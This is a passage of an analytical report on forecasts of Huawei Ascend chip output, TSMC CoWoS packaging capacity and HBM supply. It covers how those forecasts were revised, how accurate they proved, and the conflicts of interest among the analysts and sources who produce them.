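The forecasts for 2026 depend mostly on memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained enough foreign HBM for 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each, and would run out by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could make over five million if it had unlimited memory and all of China's most advanced logic capacity. The White House's "few million" may therefore have been an estimate of logic capacity alone.

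Huawei then changed the chip. Its main product for 2026, the Ascend 950PR, probably uses a slower kind of memory that is much easier to get, although Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 consists of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs using leftover and smuggled HBM, and 320,000 of a second version, the 950DT, which needs HBM. Of the 950DTs, 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. By Epoch's estimate, SemiAnalysis's forecast was therefore about right for chips with Chinese HBM but a poor guide to Huawei's total. Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, but the match is weaker support than it appears because half of that total, the 750,000, is itself a press figure.

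Others estimate computing power instead of counting chips. Feith (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. Epoch gives the 950 a peak speed of 2 petaflops at low precision and the B300 13.5, so Epoch's 1.07 million 950s are equivalent to about 159,000 B300s, near the top of the think tank's range even without any 910Cs. Comparing a figure like 62,000 directly with one like 1.5 million therefore makes the disagreement look much larger than it is.

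### From wafers to chips

Converting SMIC's wafers into Ascend chips requires a yield, and the published yields are low. Mizuho and Morgan Stanley both put it at around 30% in 2025, and CSIS's sources at 20%. Morgan Stanley fits 78 of the 910B's dies on a wafer. A year at 7,000 wafers per month would then give

7,000 × 12 × 78 × 0.30 ≈ 2.0 million good dies,

or nearly a million 910Cs. Kessler's 200,000, if he meant 910Cs, would need only about 1,400 wafers a month, roughly 3% of SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's advanced capacity.

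But JPMorgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to packaging an Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes, according to Tom's Hardware. Of the wafers SMIC started in 2025, only those from the first four months, about 660,000 good dies, could have reached customers as finished chips that year. That delay alone could explain why Morgan Stanley's wafer figures seem to imply so many more chips than Bloomberg's sources expected.

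The size of the die matters as well. Epoch puts the 910C's dies at about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's at about 400. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and in the simplest model the yield falls exponentially with area. If 30% of the larger dies work, then on the same process

0.30^(400/665) ≈ 48%

of the smaller ones would. About 130 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, going by area, so each wafer gives about 63 good dies instead of 23. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, whose defect rate may be quite different. Still, a forecast that multiplied SMIC's 2026 wafers by the 910C's yield could be too low by more than half.

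### What taking the chips apart has settled

In a teardown, engineers open a finished chip's package, examine the dies under electron microscopes and identify who made each part and on which process. TechInsights analysed Huawei's Ascend 910B in 2024 and announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C (TechInsights, 2025). It found TSMC dies in several samples, along with an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had examined in October 2024, not a more recent product.

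This confirmed that Huawei's best chip of 2025 relied at least partly on foreign parts, as SemiAnalysis had said. It also fits SemiAnalysis's arithmetic. Huawei's shipments of 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025 would have needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, depending on how many of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, and TSMC had supplied 2.9 million. Unless packaging losses were heavy, Huawei could have made both years' Ascend chips without any dies from SMIC.

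A teardown of a few samples cannot show that SMIC made none of the 910C's dies. The House Select Committee cited the teardown in December 2025, when it argued against selling better Nvidia chips to China, and wrote that it was far from clear China could produce the 910C at scale, "or even at all". The teardown does not support that claim either. Even if a laboratory picked ten 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in every one, SMIC could plausibly have supplied up to about a quarter of all the dies. With a 26% SMIC share, that result would still occur about 5% of the time (0.74 to the tenth power). TechInsights did not have a random sample, and the chips that reach a foreign laboratory may well be older ones.

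Teardowns have settled more about what SMIC's process can do. SemiAnalysis's new laboratory took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a measured density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's several-year-old N6 process. SMIC reached this density without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits, by exposing its densest layers several times with older machines, which makes each wafer slower and more expensive to process.

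SMIC also uses N+3 for the Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware. But the Kirin's die is about 140 square millimetres, roughly a third the size of one of the 950's dies, so a good yield on the phone chip would not guarantee a good yield on the AI chip. Parts can also carry date codes. One memory package that STEEL Team and colleagues examined came from CXMT and dated from the 45th week of 2025. Date codes on more Ascend chips could show when Huawei stopped relying on its foreign stock, though not how many chips it had made.

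## How CoWoS and HBM estimates have been revised

TSMC has never published its CoWoS capacity in wafers, and nobody outside the company can check estimates of it the way engineers can open a Huawei chip to find out who made its dies. Research firms, brokers and newspapers have changed their figures many times since 2023, and those revisions give some idea of how far to trust the current ones.

Each forecast has a target date, usually the end of a year, and a vintage, the date it was first published. When TrendForce's news desk relays a figure from MoneyDJ, the forecast is still MoneyDJ's, and listing it under both names would count one estimate twice.

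### Forecasts for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025

In June 2023, DigiTimes put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 8,000 wafers per month and expected 11,000 by December and about 20,000 by the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. The same month, TrendForce forecast 12,000 for the end of 2023 in *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023). It also expected advanced packaging capacity to grow by 30% to 40% in 2024 if the equipment was ready, which implies 15,600 to 16,800 when applied to its 2023 forecast.

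These forecasts were too low. TrendForce's *Demand for NVIDIA's Blackwell Platform Expected to Boost TSMC's CoWoS Total Capacity* (April 2024) forecast nearly 40,000 wpm by the end of that year, an increase of 150%, which implies about 16,000 wpm at the end of 2023. Six months ahead, DigiTimes had been about 31% too low and TrendForce 25% too low. By the end of 2023, TSMC had apparently already reached the capacity that TrendForce's 2023 growth rate implied for the end of 2024.

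Short lead times may explain part of the miss. Tom's Hardware put lead times for packaging machines at three to six months in 2023, and TSMC placed extra orders that June and October, so some machines could still arrive by December. DigiTimes reported lead times of at least seven to nine months in July 2026, which leave TSMC much less room to add capacity that analysts didn't expect within the same year.

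Forecasts for the end of 2025 were more accurate, falling on both sides of 70,000 wpm, the level equipment makers later gave DigiTimes. In April 2024, TrendForce forecast that capacity would nearly double in 2025, to just under 80,000. MoneyDJ expected 80,000 in October 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024). DigiTimes published lower forecasts. In August 2024, its newsroom's "industry sources" expected 60,000 (Chen and Shen, *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*). Two weeks later, its research arm, DIGITIMES Research, forecast more than 65,000.

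Later estimates mostly stayed between 65,000 and 80,000 wafers a month. In December 2024, institutional investors gave Commercial Times an estimate of 70,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). Two months later, SemiMedia's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 75,000 wafers/month by end-2025* (2025) cited industry sources who expected 75,000 to 80,000. Ming-Chi Kuo, a former DIGITIMES analyst now at TF International Securities, expected about 70,000, according to *NVIDIA maintains 2025 CoWoS wafer production plan, says analyst Kuo* (2025). In August 2025, DIGITIMES gave a range of 65,000 to 75,000.

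### Forecasts for the end of 2026 and 2027

The earliest public figures for the end of 2026 differed by almost a factor of two. Chen and Shen's sources expected 70,000 to 80,000 wpm. In October 2024 MoneyDJ's supply chain sources had expected 100,000 to 120,000, but thought urgent orders from AI customers could raise that to 140,000 or 150,000. In December institutional investors told Commercial Times they expected 90,000.

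The swings more likely reflect a change of sources than a change in TSMC's plan, since nobody reported that TSMC had doubled its plan in the autumn and then cut it before Christmas. MoneyDJ's sources knew that TSMC had already given equipment makers its machine requirements for 2026, while the investors quoted by Commercial Times probably worked from models.

The revisions are clearer when each publisher is followed separately, and these figures all rose. DigiTimes's newsroom estimated 70,000 to 80,000 in August 2024, around 100,000 a year later and more than 130,000 in July 2026. The Taiwanese broker KGI raised its forecast from 95,000 to 110,000 on 1 October 2025. KGI's *3Q25 財報預覽* (2025) attributes the change to a run of large AI deals involving companies such as OpenAI, Oracle and Meta, and to more optimistic planning by suppliers. KGI raised its estimate of Nvidia's 2026 demand for CoWoS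 wafers from 495,000 to 600,000, and of Broadcom's from between 140,000 and 145,000 to 180,000, but left Amazon's unchanged.

Morgan Stanley made a larger change that November, from 100,000 to at least 120,000 to 130,000. According to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025), Jensen Huang had visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, and TSMC had then decided to add 20,000 wpm of 3 nm production. The bank inferred from this that packaging would have to grow to match, but warned that the timing depended on construction and equipment installation.

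In *TSMC*, Hou and Cai (2025) of the broker Bernstein raised their forecast to 125,000 wafers a month in December. They expected 1.25 million wafers in 2026, including some from outside packagers. An even rise from 70,000 to 125,000 a month over the year would give TSMC 1.17 million, leaving about 80,000 for the outside packagers. JPMorgan raised its forecast from 95,000 in September 2025 to 115,000 in January 2026; the later figure is from Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026). The Japanese broker Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 in July, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

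Forecasts for the end of 2027 have risen just as quickly. In February 2025 SemiMedia's sources expected TSMC to reach 150,000 in 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 KGI raised its end-of-2027 forecast from 155,000 to 170,000. KGI's *CoWoS 產能預估有進一步上修的空間* (2026) explains that its supply-chain survey suggested TSMC might give CoWoS some of the floor space at its Chiayi plant reserved for SoIC, TSMC's die-stacking method. Morgan Stanley forecast 160,000 to 170,000 in April, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026), and Chen reported at least 200,000 in July.

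KGI's revision also shows that annual output can't be inferred from an exit rate alone. KGI expected most of the extra capacity to arrive in the second half of 2027. An additional 15,000 wpm running for all six months would yield 90,000 wafers, but KGI raised its 2027 estimates for Nvidia and Broadcom by 100,000 wafers each. The other 110,000 would have to come from machines that start earlier in the year, outside packagers or other customers' allocations.

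Figures in the table are in thousands of wafers per month at year-end. The "gap" column compares the midpoint of each 2026 forecast with 130,000, the figure in AsiaAI.FYI's September 2026 summary of a TechNews report.

| Published | First publisher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gap for 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2023 | DigiTimes, in Tom's Hardware | 11 | 20 | | | | |
| Jun 2023 | TrendForce | 12 | 16–17 (implied) | | | | |
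| Mar 2024 | MoneyDJ | | Over 40 | | | | |
| Apr 2024 | TrendForce | 16 (implied) | Nearly 40 | Nearly 80 (implied) | | | |
| Aug 2024 | DigiTimes newsroom (Chen and Shen) | | | 60 | 70–80 | −42% | |
| Aug 2024 | DIGITIMES Research | | | Over 65 | | | |
| Oct 2024 | MoneyDJ, in TrendForce | | 35–40 | 80 | 140–150 | +12% | |
| Dec 2024 | Commercial Times, in TrendForce | | 35 | 70 | 90 | −31% | |
| Feb 2025 | SemiMedia | | | 75–80 | | | |
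| Mar 2025 | Ming-Chi Kuo | | | 70 | | | |
| Jun 2025 | DigiTimes's research arm | | | | 88 | −32% | |
| Aug 2025 | DIGITIMES | | | 65–75 | 100 | −23% | |
| Sep 2025 | JPMorgan | | | | 95 | −27% | |
| Oct 2025 | KGI | | | | 110 | −15% | |
| Nov 2025 | Morgan Stanley, in Deep News | | | | 120–130 | −4% | |
| Dec 2025 | Bernstein (Hou and Cai) | | | | 125 | −4% | |
| Jan 2026 | JPMorgan, in Deep News | | | | 115 | −12% | |
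| Mar 2026 | KGI | | | | | | 170 |
| Apr 2026 | Morgan Stanley, in Wallstreetcn | | | | | | 160–170 |
| Jun 2026 | Economic Daily News, in TrendForce | | | | 120–140 | 0% | |
| Jul 2026 | Mizuho, in TechNews | | | | 140 | +8% | |
| Jul 2026 | DigiTimes newsroom (Chen) | | Just over 30 | 70 | Over 130 | 0% | At least 200 |
| Sep 2026 | TechNews, in AsiaAI.FYI | | | | 130 | 0% | 260 ("by 2028") |

### What the gaps mean

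Forecasts for the end of 2026 get closer to the benchmark as the date approaches. Those made 15 months or more ahead missed by 12% to 42%, and those made 13 months or less ahead missed by at most 12%. Some of this narrowing is automatic because the benchmark is the latest press figure. A forecast published shortly before that figure is likely to be close to it, especially if the two publishers spoke to the same people.

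The accuracy of a forecast also depends less on how far ahead it was made than on the year it was for. DigiTimes and TrendForce were 25% to 31% too low for 2023 when forecasting six months ahead. For 2025, TrendForce came within 15% of 70,000 when forecasting 20 months ahead. TSMC's plans were changing quickly in 2023, whereas by 2024 it had committed to a large expansion that suppliers could see.

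Most of the errors were underestimates. Of the eight forecasts for the end of 2026 published before December 2025, only MoneyDJ's was above 130,000. Both 2023 forecasts for the end of 2024 were about half of the 35,000 to 40,000 that Epoch AI later used. The five forecasts for 2025 published in 2024 don't fit this pattern, since two were too high, two were too low and one matched. Adding 30% to every forecast to correct for the boom would have given badly wrong figures for 2025.

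An analyst can also predict TSMC's plan correctly but get its capacity wrong because TSMC later changes the plan. KGI's October 2025 forecast matched TSMC's original plan of 110,000 for the end of 2026, as equipment makers later described it to DigiTimes. The midpoint of the range that MoneyDJ's sources gave before raising it matched too. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026), citing DigiTimes, reports that TSMC decided in January 2026 to raise its CoWoS targets for both years because Nvidia, Google and others were placing urgent orders. Measured against the original 110,000, the Commercial Times figure of 90,000 was 18% too low rather than 31%.

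TSMC can change its plans faster than it used to. Jun He, its vice-president for advanced packaging, said in September 2024 that the company could build a packaging plant in under two years, and sometimes in a year and a half, down from three to five years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024). A plant that TSMC had not started when an analyst made a two-year forecast could therefore be running by the target date. TSMC can also move space between types of packaging. In December 2024, supply chain sources told Commercial Times that the former Innolux display factory TSMC had bought in Tainan had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wpm, but that TSMC would probably use part of it for other packaging methods. By January 2026, DigiTimes was reporting that both plants at the site would concentrate on CoWoS.

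Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity remain uncertain even for dates that have passed. For the end of 2024, equipment makers cited by DigiTimes put it at a little over 30,000 wafers a month, Commercial Times at 35,000, and MoneyDJ and Epoch AI at 35,000 to 40,000. DigiTimes's 2023 forecast of 20,000 was about a third below the lowest of these estimates and half the highest. Because the estimates still differ by up to a quarter two years later, missing one of them by 10% doesn't show that a forecast was wrong.

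### Testing the figures against TSMC's growth statements

TSMC has given growth rates in public, and these are the only official checks. In May 2024 the company said CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 60% a year until at least 2026, as Shilov (2024), in *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, reported. Starting from 16,000 wpm at the end of 2023, that means at least

16,000 × 1.6³ ≈ 65,500 wafers per month

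at the end of 2026. Every forecast in the table passes this test, including the 70,000 that turned out to be far too low. A rise from 16,000 to 130,000 is eightfold, or about 100% a year, whereas TSMC had promised only a little more than fourfold.

He's statement four months later was even less precise. He expected growth of over 50% a year from 2022 to 2026, or about fivefold in total, and joked that he had left the actual numbers out of his slides because customers kept complaining about the shortage. TSMC said on its October 2024 earnings call that capacity would double in 2024 and again in 2025. Chen and Li report in *TSMC denies Intel tie-up, announces CoWoS capacity doubling for 2025 AI boom* that the company stood by the 2025 doubling in April 2025.

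The doubling is more useful than the minimum growth rates because it is close to an exact figure. If capacity doubled during 2025 to 70,000, it began the year at about 35,000, in the middle of the competing estimates for the end of 2024. If it had begun at 40,000, it would have reached 80,000, more than DigiTimes, Kuo or Epoch AI estimated. Huang and Chen's *CoWoS-L production capacity gradually increasing, confirms Nvidia CEO* reports that Nvidia's Huang said in January 2025 that CoWoS capacity had quadrupled within two years. His statement provides another rough check, since four times the 8,000 that DigiTimes reported for mid-2023 is 32,000. But Huang was speaking informally, as a customer, and the 8,000 is itself a press figure.

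In 2026 TSMC gave a higher growth rate, more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, cited the rate at a symposium in Silicon Valley in April, according to New Kerala's *TSMC Sees 70% Annual Growth in 2nm Chip Capacity Through 2028*. Speaking in Taiwan in May, TSMC vice-president B.Z. Tien applied it to CoWoS and SoIC together, Focus Taiwan reported.

Whether the forecasts for 2027 pass this test depends on the 2022 capacity, which is unpublished. If it was 10,000 wpm, the minimum for 2027 is about 190,000, so DigiTimes's 200,000 passes but KGI's 170,000 and Morgan Stanley's forecast fail. If it was 8,000, the minimum is about 151,000 and all three pass. TSMC has also not said whether the rate refers to capacity at year-end or over the whole year. Its statement therefore cannot settle the disagreement between the brokers and DigiTimes. In June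 2026, TrendForce expected TSMC to expand by more than 60% by 2027. That would raise capacity from 130,000 to at least 208,000, which supports DigiTimes's forecast, but the 130,000 is another press figure.

The official statements do show that TSMC's public outlook has changed a great deal. The rate He gave in 2024 implied at least five times the 2022 level by the end of 2026. Hou's rate, with growth of 60% in 2027, implies about twelve times the 2022 level by the same date. TSMC was either very cautious in 2024 or raised its plans sharply afterwards, and the DigiTimes report of January 2026 suggests that at least some of the difference came from new plans. TSMC's executives, like some outsiders, forecast too little in 2024.

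### The order-cut reports of January 2025

Almost every other revision was upward, but in the days before TSMC's earnings call on 16 January 2025, the Taiwanese press reported that the company's biggest customers were cutting CoWoS orders. The reports concerned CoWoS-S, the version that uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer, as in Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips mostly use CoWoS-L, which has small silicon bridges inside a moulded layer and allows larger packages.

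The most specific claim came from the Japanese bank Nomura. In *TSMC CoWoS Order Cut Rumors Resurface*, the forum user XYang2023 posted a machine translation of a Taiwanese report on the bank's note. Nomura's analyst, Ming-Tsung Cheng, expected Nvidia to cut its CoWoS-S orders at TSMC and UMC by as much as 80% because it was discontinuing its Hopper chips and demand was limited for the GB200A, a new Blackwell product, and sluggish for its successor, the GB300A. He estimated that the cut would amount to 50,000 units (presumably wafers) in 2025 and reduce TSMC's revenue by 1% to 2%.

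In that note, Cheng expected AI to account for more than 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, kept his recommendation to buy the shares, and did not predict a fall in TSMC's AI business. If 50,000 wafers were 80% of Nvidia's CoWoS-S orders, the orders had totaled about 62,500 wafers. Kuo put Nvidia's total plan for the year at about 370,000 wafers.

Other analysts described a move between the two versions. Morgan Stanley's supply-chain checks suggested that AMD and Broadcom had given up some CoWoS-S capacity, which Nvidia would take over and convert to CoWoS-L. Wccftech quotes the bank as blaming "weaker demand", which gave readers a reason to expect a slump. TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025) relates that Commercial Times also reported that the two companies had given up capacity but added that total demand for CoWoS had not changed, while Economic Daily News led with the 80% cut.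 Kuo also thought Nvidia was deliberately changing technology, according to GuruFocus' *Nvidia to Reduce CoWoS-S Capacity, Focus on CoWoS-L Technology*.

On TSMC's call the day after those reports, Rick Hsu of Daiwa Securities asked about the "market noises" (TSMC, 2025). C.C. Wei replied, "That's a rumor, I assure you," and said that orders would not fall and were continuing to increase. This was much more direct than TSMC's usual refusal to comment on rumours. But Hsu had asked about CoWoS as a whole, so Wei's answer did not settle whether Nvidia was cutting CoWoS-S.

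Huang responded the same day at the opening of an SPIL plant in Taichung. When a reporter asked whether Nvidia was cutting orders, he said that demand remained strong but the kind of packaging Nvidia needed was changing, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says its advanced packaging technology needs are changing* (2025). The Taipei Times (2025) quoted him as saying that Nvidia would "transition the CoWoS-S capacity" to CoWoS-L. He therefore denied that total orders were falling but confirmed much of what Nomura had said about CoWoS-S.

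Worries about cuts to Nvidia's packaging orders returned in March. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Orders Reportedly Face Decline Concerns as Hopper Ends* (2025) cited a Commercial Times report in which supply chain sources said that the orders could decline as Hopper reached the end of its life, and that TSMC no longer urgently needed to outsource some CoWoS steps. The article did not give the size of the cut. Kuo replied at almost the same time that Nvidia's plan for 370,000 wafers had hardly changed since the last quarter of 2024, and that changes of a few per cent were normal.

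Later evidence supports Kuo, Wei and Huang on total demand. Epoch AI estimates, from chip sales and not from reported orders, that Nvidia's CoWoS use doubled between 2024 and 2025. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, and the four chip designers that Epoch AI tracks took about 90% of world supply, which would be hard to explain if demand had collapsed.

Nomura was right that Nvidia was moving away from CoWoS-S. In January 2025 TrendForce expected CoWoS-L to rise from around 15% of the CoWoS total in 2024 to between 50% and 60% in 2025 (*TSMC Reportedly Building Two More CoWoS Facilities, Debunking Order Cut Rumors*, 2025). Applied to Epoch's figure of about 644,000 wafers for 2025, those shares give 322,000 to 386,000 wafers of CoWoS-L and 258,000 to 322,000 of other versions. If capacity in 2024 rose evenly from 16,000 to 37,500 wpm, the other versions used about 273,000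 wafers that year. So they probably held roughly steady across the industry, while CoWoS-L supplied nearly all the growth.

Headlines reporting a cut were not enough to show that a forecast of 70,000 or 75,000 wpm for the end of 2025 was too high. An analyst also needed to know which version of CoWoS the cut covered, and whether the machines would sit idle or be used for another version.

### HBM forecasts and qualification

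Forecasts for high-bandwidth memory also started too low. In June 2023, TrendForce estimated that AI accelerators would carry 290 million gigabytes of HBM that year and expected growth of 30% or more in 2024, to at least 377 million gigabytes. According to Epoch AI's later figures, the four big chip designers used about two-thirds of the $18.4 billion HBM market in 2024, or about $12 billion. At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, that buys between 600 million and 1.2 billion gigabytes. The words "or more" keep TrendForce's forecast from being strictly wrong, but 377 million gigabytes is more than a third below even the low end of that range.

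Errors about product design add to errors about volume. In April 2024 TrendForce expected Nvidia's B200 to carry 288 gigabytes of memory in twelve-layer stacks in 2025. Nvidia introduced that amount with the B300 instead. An analyst who multiplied B200 sales by 288 gigabytes would have overestimated the memory those chips used by half, since the eight-layer version has 192.

Unlike CoWoS, HBM from each memory maker must pass the chip designer's tests, known as qualification, before it counts as supply for that designer's chips. A factory can therefore have plenty of HBM capacity but make no HBM that Nvidia will buy.

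For months, reports conflicted over whether Samsung's HBM3E memory had passed Nvidia's tests. In May 2024 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the chips were failing because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung denied. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June that Samsung had not failed and that the engineering was unfinished. In August Reuters reported that the eight-layer version had passed, but Samsung said only that testing was proceeding as planned. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Samsung had won approval in December.

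These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Memory that needs more engineering work has not yet qualified, whether or not the result is described as a failure, and a part can pass technical tests months before the customer approves it for supply. The eight-layer and twelve-layer versions also had to qualify separately. But if Bloomberg's date was right, a forecast that counted Samsung's HBM3E lines as Nvidia supply from August would have included them too early.

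The next generation, HBM4, brought similar uncertainty, this time about SK Hynix. In March 2026 KGI reported that the company's HBM4 performed slightly below Nvidia's latest standard and competitors' parts. It said that redesigning the base die, the controller at the bottom of the stack, could delay shipments by about three months. KGI also lowered its estimate of the share of Nvidia's 2026 CoWoS capacity that would go to Rubin chips, which need HBM4, from at least half to less than half.

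KGI barely changed its estimate of each customer's total CoWoS allocation for 2026, but it assumed that Nvidia would use the wafers for more Blackwell chips, which take the older memory. The CoWoS figures alone therefore did not reflect the change in the expected mix of chips, or in the computing power that Nvidia could sell that year.

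## Who pays for the estimates and who trades on them

The firms that publish the figures, the suppliers that provide them and the investors who read them all have money at stake. A forecast can move a share price long before anyone learns whether it was right. Still, many CoWoS and HBM forecasts went wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a change in TSMC's plans.

### What the publishers sell

SemiAnalysis sells its accelerator and HBM model to three kinds of customer. Large cloud companies and chip designers use it to estimate how many AI chips their rivals will deploy. Investors use it to forecast the revenue of companies in the supply chain. Foundries, packagers and other suppliers use it to decide how much capacity to build and to learn how much packaging capacity customers have already booked.

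A company planning a factory wants an accurate figure, so this income should mostly reward accuracy. But some customers are probably also sources. If a packager tells SemiAnalysis about its bookings and then buys the model to find out how tight the market is, the estimate it gets is partly based on its own information. The model could also affect the market. If it showed a packaging shortage in 2027, chip designers would have a reason to book early and ask for more than they need, and those bookings would make the shortage look worse in the next edition.

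TrendForce sells memberships to the industry it surveys. Its bulletin on the server market costs $7,700 a year on its own, or $5,500 when added to a larger package. Some memory subscribers can schedule a call with TrendForce's analysts every quarter and arrange to meet them in person. Gold members receive contract prices, the prices memory makers negotiate with their large customers, before TrendForce updates its website. Learning of a price rise even slightly early could help someone who trades memory shares.

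The companies that negotiate contract prices are also the obvious sources for them. Memory makers want the published price to be high and buyers want it to be low, so their biases may partly cancel out. That is less likely for CoWoS estimates, because most of the suppliers who answer questions benefit from a high figure.

DigiTimes has more than 1,200 corporate customers and says 70% of its customers are in the information and communications technology industry. It also licenses its articles to companies for use in their marketing and sells them webinars, promotional websites, and interviews tied to product launches. A toolmaker could therefore be a source for a story, a subscriber and an advertiser at the same time. There is no sign that such a payment has ever changed a CoWoS figure. A subtler bias toward optimism is more likely, since most of DigiTimes's customers would rather read that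 their market is growing.

Brokers earn commissions when their clients trade, and a surprising forecast generates trading whether it is right or wrong. The large banks also earn fees for helping companies sell new shares, so a bank that wants a chipmaker's business has a reason to publish favorable research about that chipmaker.

### Who may hold the shares

Banks have to disclose some of these interests. UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* lists its interests in SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM. The analyst who covers the company, a member of the analyst's team or someone in one of their households owns SK Hynix shares. A US subsidiary of UBS makes a market in the company's securities, meaning it stands ready to buy and sell them. UBS also has a short position, equal to at least 0.5% of the listed shares, that gains when the price falls.

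UBS rated the shares a "Buy" on all 40 dates it lists between May 2023 and July 2026. Over that period the price rose from 87,200 to 1,401,000 won, so the rating was good whatever the analyst's household owned. The short position may offset other holdings. UBS publishes these interests, so readers can at least take them into account.

SemiAnalysis has stricter rules on paper. Its *Compliance Polices* requires staff to get approval for every trade and restricts trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities, as well as in any others that feature prominently in the company's recent or planned articles. SemiAnalysis does not belong to FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerages, but says its research practices meet FINRA's standards. A qualified supervisor reviews its research for institutional investors before publication, but not its newsletter, which is the part of its work that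 the public and the press mostly see.

TrendForce and DigiTimes disclose less. Neither TrendForce's membership list nor DigiTimes's description of its services names the company's owners or sets out rules on staff trading. Both firms may well have such rules, but readers of their CoWoS figures cannot tell whether the staff who produced them were free to buy shares in TSMC's suppliers before publication.

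Korean prosecutors charged an analyst at the broker now called Hana Securities with having colleagues buy shares before his reports came out and sell them afterwards. The trades went through accounts belonging to the broker's chief executive and the analyst's mother-in-law, and the chief executive's account gained about 139.6 million won, according to Financial News (2026). A trial court ruled that this was fraudulent trading. Business newspapers had named the analyst among the country's best every year from 2014 to 2020.

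In the other case, Korean financial authorities decided in November 2026 to fine journalists and others about 5 billion won (roughly $3 million), according to *'호재성 기사' 이용 주식 선행매매…언론사 기자 등에 과징금 50억* (2026) in the Korean business daily 이데일리. Some had bought shares and then published favourable articles about the companies. Others had traded on details of unpublished stories taken from a newsroom's internal system. Neither case concerned capacity estimates, but someone could trade in the same way on a story about a large equipment order.

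### What the informants stand to gain

An equipment maker benefits from talk of a large expansion even if it says nothing untrue. Its sales depend on how much capacity its customers add each year, so a modest change in a capacity forecast can mean a large change in expected orders. On the figures DigiTimes published in July 2026, going from 130,000 wafers per month to 200,000 in 2027 takes machines for another 70,000, while going to the market's highest figure of 260,000 takes machines for another 130,000:

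(260,000 − 130,000) ÷ (200,000 − 130,000) ≈ 1.86.

A capacity forecast that is 30% higher therefore implies 86% more machines. Investors who believe the higher forecast should pay considerably more for a toolmaker's shares, which its managers often own. A lower forecast reduces the implied number of machines just as sharply, so a toolmaker has little reason to volunteer that an expansion may be late.

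Buyers of memory have the opposite interest, because they want suppliers to believe they are well stocked when they negotiate prices. In July 2026 Morgan Stanley's analysts noted that some cloud companies described their stocks of memory as ample, and that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had reportedly secured about 90% of what it needed, though that figure is unconfirmed.

Some investors have paid informants through expert networks, firms that arrange calls between investors and people who work in an industry. Most such calls are legal, but employees may not pass on confidential information for others to trade on. Manosha Karunatilaka, an account manager at TSMC, passed on such information through an expert network called Primary Global Research. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and securities fraud and received an 18-month prison sentence, according to Courthouse News' *Inside Trader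 Sentenced to 18 Months*.

Prosecutors said the firm had paid Karunatilaka more than $35,000 between January 2008 and June 2010. At an earlier hearing, he told the judge that he received $200 for each conversation and that TSMC did not know about the payments, Courthouse News reported. At that rate, the payments would cover at least 175 calls, about six a month. He admitted that his information had led to more than $1 million in trading gains.

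This was a channel check in which the source had first-hand knowledge, and the information was good enough to make money. An analyst who obtained TSMC's actual CoWoS capacity from an employee today would have the most accurate estimate on the market, but would also be in serious legal trouble. That risk may be one reason published checks are so vague about whom the analysts asked.

### The sale of SK Hynix shares in September 2024

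The best-known dispute over an HBM forecast concerns a share sale two days before the forecast came out. On Friday 13 September 2024, Morgan Stanley's Seoul branch carried out orders to sell 1,011,719 shares of SK Hynix, according to *Morgan Stanley faces scrutiny for large stock sale before downgrading SK hynix*, in The Korea Times. The branch had sold 351,228 the day before, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Exchange Investigates Morgan Stanley Over 'SK Hynix Front-Running Allegations'*. JPMorgan, the second-largest seller on the 13th, sold 500,000.

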